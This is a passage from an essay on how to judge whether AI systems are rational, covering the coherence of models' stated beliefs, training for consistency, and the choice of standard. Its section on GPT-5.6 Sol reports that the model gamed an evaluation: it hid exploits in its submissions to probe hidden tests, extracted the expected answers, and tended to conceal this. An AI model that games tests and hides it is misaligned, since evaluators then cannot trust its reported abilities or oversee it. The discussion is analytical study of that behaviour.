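More charitably, the models may have had desires but not believed that a sponsor existed. They may also have treated good work as something they owed the user, just as a conscientious translator works equally carefully for a charity they love and one they find dull. But the entries were worse when the prompt promised harmful outcomes, so the models didn't ignore the promise. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models' behaviour may respond to values that training instilled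 on purpose, but not to the ones that appear in forced choices.

Zhou and Ackerman cite a study from earlier in 2026 in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A preference may therefore predict what a model says about closely related matters without making it try harder.

This gap makes it hard to ascribe desires to the models on almost any of the accounts discussed so far. List requires states that motivate the agent, and a ranking that never affects the quality of the agent's work seems to motivate it very little. Dennett's test is how well the intentional stance predicts behaviour, and here its predictions are wrong. The models would be irrational if they wanted the lives saved and didn't bother to write a good essay, but the experiment gives us reason to doubt that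 they want this, so it doesn't show that they are irrational.

Zhou and Ackerman looked only at the quality of short texts and left out the latest frontier models because of cost. A model that works for hours with tools has many more ways to pursue a goal than one that writes a single essay.

### Whether stated beliefs fit together

The evidence about beliefs comes mostly from forecasts. A tester can check whether a model's credences are coherent without waiting to see what happens, by calculating how much a clever bettor could take from it. Andrews proposes the following measure, where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's credence in event *i*, *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is the bettor's stake on it, and **1**<sub>*i*</sub>(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 if it doesn't:

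$$L(p) = \max_{b}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i b_i\,\big(\mathbf{1}_i(\omega) - p_i\big), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \leq 1$$

The score is the largest profit per dollar staked that the bettor can guarantee whatever happens. The robot with a credence of 0.6 both that the door is locked and that it isn't would score 0.10, because it loses $20 on two bets of $100 each. The philosopher and statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that the score is zero exactly when the credences fit the laws of probability, so if the score is zero, no further test of the same answers could find a fault in them.

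Language models are not fully coherent. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), cited by Andrews, found systematic incoherence in several families of models. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues asked models for logically linked forecasts, such as the chance that an event would happen and the chance that it wouldn't. Even models that reasoned at length gave substantially inconsistent forecasts. Models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate, which suggests that coherence can be a useful sign of accuracy, though it doesn't guarantee it.

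Models also have trouble learning from evidence. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that models don't apply Bayes's rule correctly. The rule implies that an agent shouldn't expect new evidence to raise or lower its credence on average. The robot with the door sensor meets this requirement. It starts with a credence of 0.30 that the door is locked. There is a 34% chance that the sensor will report "locked", which would raise the credence to 0.79, and a 66% chance that it will report "unlocked", which would lower it to about 0.05. The average of these two credences, weighted by their chances, is 0.30. Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the language models they tested violated a version of this requirement.

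An observer learns little from a model's credence, even a coherent one, if the model doesn't act on it. Suppose a language model plans routes for the delivery robot. On two mornings it puts the chance of a trolley at one half, and the trip times are the same, but it reliably recommends the corridor on one morning and the loop on the other. Something besides its stated credence must be affecting the choice. Yamin and colleagues (2026) tested for this by asking models for probabilities in decision tasks, and according to Andrews, the answers didn't fully explain the models' choices.

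This result may mean that the models have beliefs they fail to act on, which would be irrational. Or their stated probabilities may not be their beliefs, and their choices may follow from other beliefs that they don't report.

Echenique and Saito's test could help here because it doesn't rely on stated probabilities, but Andrews found no study that had applied it to a language model.

### Whether training for consistency works

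Developers can train a model to be more consistent, but this may only teach it to pass the test rather than make it more rational. Buchanan and Foster's last experiment helps address this question because they trained Llama 3.1 (8B) in two ways. Both versions were trained so that the model's scores for different portfolios would match a utility function with a chosen value of β. The first was trained mainly to match that function. The second was also penalised for particular inconsistencies, such as favouring an option because of its position or changing the odds between two options when a worse third one was added.

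| Version of the model | No cycles | Identical options treated alike | Worse third option ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Nearly indifferent to risk: utility only | 1.000 | 0.606 | 0.355 |
| Nearly indifferent to risk: with penalties | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.948 |
| More risk-averse: utility only | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.587 |
| More risk-averse: with penalties | 0.958 | 0.987 | 0.800 |

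The training gave the models attitudes to risk close to those Buchanan and Foster wanted. With the penalties, the estimated values of β on choices the models hadn't seen before were 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. But matching the utility function made both models much more sensitive to a worse third option than before training. The penalties removed most or all of this added sensitivity. In the risk-averse model, however, cycles became slightly more common, occurring in 5 of 120 sets of three portfolios.

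These results suggest that a model can be consistent in one kind of choice and inconsistent in another. A model can learn a precise utility function for choices between two options and still fail to apply it when there are three. The comparison is imperfect because the two nearly risk-indifferent versions also differed in their training data and settings. Still, anyone who trained a model on one test of rationality and reported only that test would have missed the damage.

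More encouragingly, Andrews reports that when Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for predicting real events well, its forecasts also became more consistent. The training didn't reward consistency or include the consistency test, so the model can't have been learning to pass that test. The result fits Hofweber and colleagues' idea that rewarding a model for truth makes it subject to the norms of belief. Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that follows Bayes's rule, and the models then reasoned better on new tasks as well.

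Whether a model that passes a consistency test has become rational also depends on the standard. Under the standard of consistent choice, an agent is rational if its choices would satisfy the axioms in every situation, even if training produced this pattern. Passing is only evidence of rationality under a standard that requires reasoning. In practice nobody can test every situation, and Andrews's guarantee covers only the answers that the tester has collected. He also warns that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible beliefs and goals.

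A stricter test would be to train a model on some axioms and kinds of decision, then examine it on others, in new wordings and with something at stake. Buchanan and Foster trained an attitude to risk into their models, but they leave open whether it would carry over to decisions other than investing, or last if the models reasoned at length before choosing.

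## Judging a particular system

Tests like Buchanan and Foster's give results for one model and one kind of decision. Many people want a broader answer, such as that language models are rational or that no machine can be. Such an answer assumes that one verdict covers every system of a given kind. The alternative is to judge each system separately.

The forum post *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* judges language models as a class, arguing that learning to predict text doesn't directly promote true beliefs or success in reaching goals. On this view, a language model reasons well only because it imitates good reasoning it has seen, so it can fail whenever it starts to imitate something else. This is a good reason to expect sudden lapses from a model that has only learned to predict text, but a weaker one if developers have also rewarded the model for solving problems or making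 accurate forecasts.

Verdicts about people in general have the same weakness. L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that normal people must have a competence for reasoning that matches the correct theory, even if they often make mistakes, because the theory rests on human intuitions. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, object that students with no training in statistics differ markedly in how well they reason about everyday problems, and that teaching improves their reasoning. Language models vary too, and even a single model can become more consistent when it reasons before answering. Knowing what kind of system they are judging helps testers guess where it will fail, but they still have to check that particular system.

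### Six questions

Calling a particular system rational has no definite meaning until the judge has answered six questions:

- Which entity is the judgement about: the trained network, a character it plays, or the network with its memory and tools?
- What is its goal?
- What information did it have?
- How much time, memory and computing power could it use?
- Over what range of situations should it do well?
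- Which standard of rationality applies?

Comparisons of machines with people can easily overlook the resources each has. In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) recommend "species-fair" tests, which take account of the limits of both. If a model must answer with a single letter, a bad answer may be due to that restriction, and the model might do better with room to reason.

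*Foundations of Rationality*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, points out that formal models of rationality cover only narrow, well-defined domains and largely don't capture everyday reasoning, which draws on analogies and background knowledge. A precise judgment of a system's rationality will therefore usually apply to only one domain.

### Which entity

A delivery robot has one body and one program, so it is clear which entity took the loop. A single language model, however, can take part in thousands of conversations at once. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers who or what would have a language model's mental states, if there are any. The candidates include the model itself, a physical instance (a chip running the model), and a virtual instance (the model taking part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on). Of these three, the paper favours the virtual instance,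 because the model's attention mechanism links earlier and later parts of a conversation. It also adds two candidates based on the characters, or personas, that a model can adopt.

Whether a system has contradicted itself can depend on whether the judgement is about the network or the character it is playing. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was playing a role when an experimenter asked whether it was a large language model. It said that it was, but that it was also an engineer. When the experimenters changed its internal activations to move it away from its usual assistant character, it said that it wasn't a language model. The network contradicted itself, but the two answers may have come from different characters, neither of which contradicted itself.

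The judge needs an independent way to count agents, and the same is true for Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation creates a separate agent. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers a possible one by translating statements about an agent's identity into conditions an engineer can check. For example, "its name is Alice" could mean that the name appears in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. "It protects privacy" could mean that a privacy policy is in its context or that a certain tool is turned off. A judge could then count two runs as the same agent if the same conditions hold in both.

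Memory and tools also affect the verdict. Suppose a language model directs the delivery robot and keeps a file of notes, one of which reads "corridor closed until Friday". The same model sends the robot around the loop if it has the note and into the corridor if it doesn't. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that such written memories are close to beliefs in Fodor's sense, since they are meaningful sentences that directly affect what the agent does. If so, the belief about the corridor belongs to the model and its notes together.

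*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes evaluating the whole run of such a system, including every model call, tool call and result. Two agents may complete the same number of tasks but have different weaknesses. For instance, after an error, one might try something else while the other keeps repeating the failed call. Upreti and colleagues expect such differences to predict which kinds of work each agent will fail at, but they haven't yet tested this.

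A buyer should judge the whole system, since that is what they will use. A developer who wants to build many products on the same network needs to know how that network behaves across prompts and characters.

### Which goal

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi distinguish irrational behaviour from behaviour that only seems irrational to people who don't know the agent's goal. They report a definition under which behaviour is irrational if it is suboptimal for every possible goal. No behaviour meets this definition, because Shah's utility function always provides a goal that the behaviour serves perfectly. The definition is usable only if the judge first limits which goals to consider.

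An animal's goals are fairly easy to identify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses in most situations. No such list exists for language models, and their beliefs are uncertain too. If a model says one thing and then the opposite, it isn't obvious which statement reflects its belief. A model that acts, such as a coding agent, provides better evidence because its actions can conflict with what it says.

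Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that people often judge language models by the wrong goal. Developers train a model to predict the next token, but users expect it to be truthful and consistent. A model that invents a fact or contradicts itself might therefore be rational by its training goal.

Excusing a language model's mistakes by pointing to its training goal seems too generous. Developers use prediction error to score a network during training, but the finished product usually has a different purpose. A law firm that uses a language model to find cases needs real ones, and an invented case is no use, however probable its wording. The training goal may explain the mistake, but an assessor should still judge the model on the task it is used for.

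### Strange behaviour in other cultures

Some behaviour may still make no sense after a judge has settled on an entity and a goal. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare the puzzle of impressive language models that behave in apparently irrational ways with one that social scientists have faced when studying other cultures. In both cases, the question is how an outsider should understand strange behaviour and whether it is ever appropriate to call it irrational.

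The best-known version of this debate concerns the Azande of central Africa. In the 1930s, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard held that their beliefs about witchcraft and oracles were logical but mistaken. The philosopher Peter Winch challenged this in 1964. As Overing summarises his argument, people's sense of reality depends on the conventions of their society, so unrelated communities may have standards of rationality that nobody can compare. Still, according to *Understanding a Primitive Society*, a critical discussion of his argument, Winch regarded the magical practices of his own society as irrational.

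Browning and Theunissen recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists developed in response to such problems. A pluralist accepts more than one kind of explanation, and a pragmatist chooses between them according to what the explanation is for. Browning and Theunissen argue that these approaches also help people recognise when it is appropriate to regard behaviour as irrational and better explained by something other than the agent's reasons.

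For example, *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) objects that calling a language model's invented facts "hallucinations" hides the source of these mistakes, which is the way the model predicts the next token. An engineer who wants to reduce the mistakes needs that explanation. But when a user asks a model to plan a journey, the user's wish to arrive before noon may be a more useful explanation of the model's choice of train. Both kinds of explanation can be right for the same model.

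Thagard and Nisbett offer a more definite rule for when to call behaviour irrational. They compare five principles of charity, which range from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never calling them irrational. They defend the middle one, which says we should call people irrational only if we have an evidence-based account of what they are doing instead of following the norm.

One of Thagard and Nisbett's examples concerns two hospitals, one with 15 births a day and the other with 45. If boys and girls are equally likely, at least 60% of the babies will be boys on about 30% of days at the small hospital and about 12% of days at the large one. Many people think that an unusual proportion of boys is equally likely at both. Thagard and Nisbett think it is fair to call this mistake irrational, because there is evidence that people without statistical training use more familiar,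 deterministic ways of reasoning rather than statistical ones.

Thagard and Nisbett also discuss a contradictory concept held by the Berbers of central Morocco. People with a certain religious status are supposed to have been chosen by God, although their neighbours actually choose them. The anthropologist Ernest Gellner argued that an interpreter who insists on making this concept consistent will misdescribe the society. Thagard and Nisbett's rule allows the interpreter to accept that the concept is contradictory and explain it by its social role.

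The rule works well for machines because testers can often find out what a system does instead. The rule doesn't settle whether the norms apply to the system at all, so a judge still has to rule out that the system is arational.

### When a departure from the norm pays

Some behaviour needs no charitable interpretation because it is the best thing to do, even though it departs from perfect rationality. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list four such departures that can lead to the best result.

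| Departure | When it can be best |
|---|---|
| Settling for a good enough option | Time or computing power is limited |
| Acting at random | The agent is still learning, or an opponent could exploit a habit |
| Passing up the most profitable action | Others act irrationally or are hostile |
| Copying human biases | The agent works with people |

Suppose a guard robot can check only one of two doors each night, and a burglar has studied its habits. If the robot always checks the same door, it never catches the burglar. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it catches the burglar half the time, whichever door the burglar picks. An observer who sees only the coin tosses might think the robot has no plan.

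The third departure can be the best choice when two delivery robots meet at a narrow doorway. Going first takes 10 seconds if the other robot gives way and 60 seconds if it doesn't, while waiting takes 25 seconds either way. If the chance that the other robot gives way is *p*, going first takes 60 − 50*p* seconds on average. A robot that assumes the other will behave sensibly goes first, but waiting is faster on average if *p* is below 0.7.

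Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also cite a 2020 experiment by Chen and colleagues on comparing options with each other instead of calculating the value of each. People often regard comparing as irrational, but it did better than calculating when the calculations were very noisy, and a program that learned to maximise its reward adopted it. Language models that change their choice between two portfolios when someone adds a worse third one may therefore not be irrational, but showing this would require evidence that their own calculations are that noisy.

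### A chess engine

The table gives possible answers to the six questions for three systems.

| | Chess engine | Model that follows the order | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Program on a given computer | Network giving one-letter answers | Network with its tools |
| Goal | Win the game | Choose the better investment | Solve the task, or pass its tests |
| Information | The whole position | Return and risk of each option | The instructions and what it finds |
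| Resources | Time on the clock | No reasoning before the answer | What the test allows |
| Range | Legal chess positions | Pairs of investments in either order | A set of software tasks |
| Standard | Best use of limited computation | Consistent choice | Best action |

The chess engine plays chess very well and does nothing else. Nobody can check every program its computer could run, but a tester can show that the engine beats every known rival on the same machine. That is good evidence that it is close to the best chess program the machine could run.

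If a system's goal is to win a game, strange moves don't count against its rationality, because only their effect on the result matters. Falk (2025) points out in *the strangeness of artificial intelligence?* that programs for chess, Go and the video game StarCraft often behave in very non-human ways, because they learn by trial and error without human examples.

The chess engine can't plan a delivery, but that doesn't make it irrational about deliveries, because it has no goals or information about them. Someone who calls only versatile agents rational can refuse to call the engine rational. They have a different view of how wide a range of situations a rational agent must handle, but can still agree about how well the engine plays chess.

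Whether a chess engine counts as rational also depends on whether the standard is the quality of its moves or the reasoning behind them. Many engines can use endgame tablebases, which store the result of every position with only a few pieces left. An engine plays these positions perfectly by looking up the answer. If rationality requires reasoning, the engine is a better candidate earlier in the game, when it compares lines of play and sometimes makes mistakes.

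### A model that follows the order

The second system is a language model that chooses whichever of two investments is listed first, so reversing the order changes its choice. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the order carries information. Upreti and colleagues want an agent's responses to stay the same under irrelevant changes and to vary under relevant ones. The model should take the order into account if the user has written "my favourite first", but not if a computer shuffled the list.

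If a model chooses between two investments by their position in a list, it fails the standard of consistent choice when the list is shuffled, but how much it loses depends on the investments. Because it picks the worse one half the time, it loses an average of $5 if the better one is worth $10 more, and 5 cents if the difference is 10 cents.

A developer could add a program that makes Buchanan and Foster's correction by querying the network in both orders. The network would be as inconsistent as before, but the two together would choose consistently. If the second query costs 10 cents and reliably finds the better investment, it is worth paying for when the investments differ by $10 but not when they differ by 10 cents. So by the standard of limited computation, the flip can be rational.

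In the case of the $10 difference, Thagard and Nisbett's rule allows the judge to call the model's choice irrational if norms of choice apply to the model. Testers can offer the model two identical options and see that it still favours the first, so they can say what it does instead of following those norms. This explanation is also non-rational in Browning and Theunissen's sense, because it predicts the choice from the position of the options without reference to anything the model wants.

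### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three scores

In June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

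METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. In one task, the model hid exploits in some of its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

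The estimate depends enormously on how METR counts these attempts.

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval | Goal by which this scores the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Solve the task within the rules |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Neither, where the two goals conflict |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Pass the tests by any means |

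METR was measuring ability and doesn't offer these scorings as theories of the model's goals. Still, each scoring requires a goal to define success. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids choosing between solving the task and passing its tests as the goal, but only by removing the runs in which the model passed the tests without solving the task.

Extracting the answer was rational if the goal is to pass by any means, just as it was rational for the vacuum cleaner that scored points for picking up dirt to dump it and pick it up again. If the goal is to solve the task within the rules, the model failed, but it may not have been irrational, because it could have misunderstood the rules and acted sensibly on what it believed. METR thinks that the prompts and exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It also reports that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour,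 which is some evidence against a misunderstanding.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. Counting them as failures could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. METR relies instead on the long-term trend and on other scores from OpenAI, and concludes that the model's software skills aren't significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

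To help identify the model's goal, a tester could give it new tasks, state plainly that using an exploit counts as failure, and leave some exploits available. If the cheating stopped, the model had probably misunderstood what counted as success. If the model kept cheating and hid it, a goal of passing by any means would explain its behavior better. Even so, more than one account of its beliefs may fit the results, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that there may be no fact about which one is true.

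### Choosing the standard to suit the verdict

A sceptic could say that each of the six questions gives a judge another way to reach the verdict they want. For example, an admirer of GPT-5.6 Sol can credit it with the goal of passing the tests, and a critic of the chess engine can fault it for failing to do something unrelated to chess.

Thagard and Nisbett describe the same habit in research on people. When subjects bet badly in experiments, defenders of their rationality say the subjects wanted amusement or self-esteem rather than money. The organisation theorist James March listed seven kinds of constraint that theorists had assumed so that they could still count human choices as rational. Thagard and Nisbett complain that these assumptions let a theorist explain away almost any departure from the norm.

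Some arithmetic shows how much this freedom is worth. Suppose a system that acts at random has a 20% chance of passing each of four independent tests of rationality. If the judge may choose the test after seeing the results, the chance that the system passes at least one is

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$$

Requiring the judge to name the test beforehand removes this advantage, and the chance falls back to 20%. The same goes for the other five questions, so the judge should write down all six answers before looking at the results. METR's usual rule was already to count cheating as failure, so 11.3 hours is the figure to report, although the rule doesn't make it reliable.

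Fixing the standard doesn't stop someone from inventing an excuse later, so the judge also has to test excuses on new situations. Suppose someone defends the model that favours the first option by saying it assumes users list the best option first. The model should then stop favouring the first option when the user says the list is in random order. The excuse fails if it doesn't, but if it does, the judge has learned something about the model that the original test didn't show.

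Two judges may still choose different standards in advance and reach different verdicts on the same model. An investor may want a model that picks the better portfolio almost every time, while an economist may want one whose choices never depend on the order of the options. Both verdicts can be right, as long as each judge states which standard they used.

A standard can also turn out to be bad. Thagard and Nisbett think standards of reasoning improve over time, as scientific theories do, and that a mismatch between a standard and people's behaviour sometimes shows that the standard needs to change. A judge who revises a standard for this reason should then test the system again on situations that were not used in the revision.
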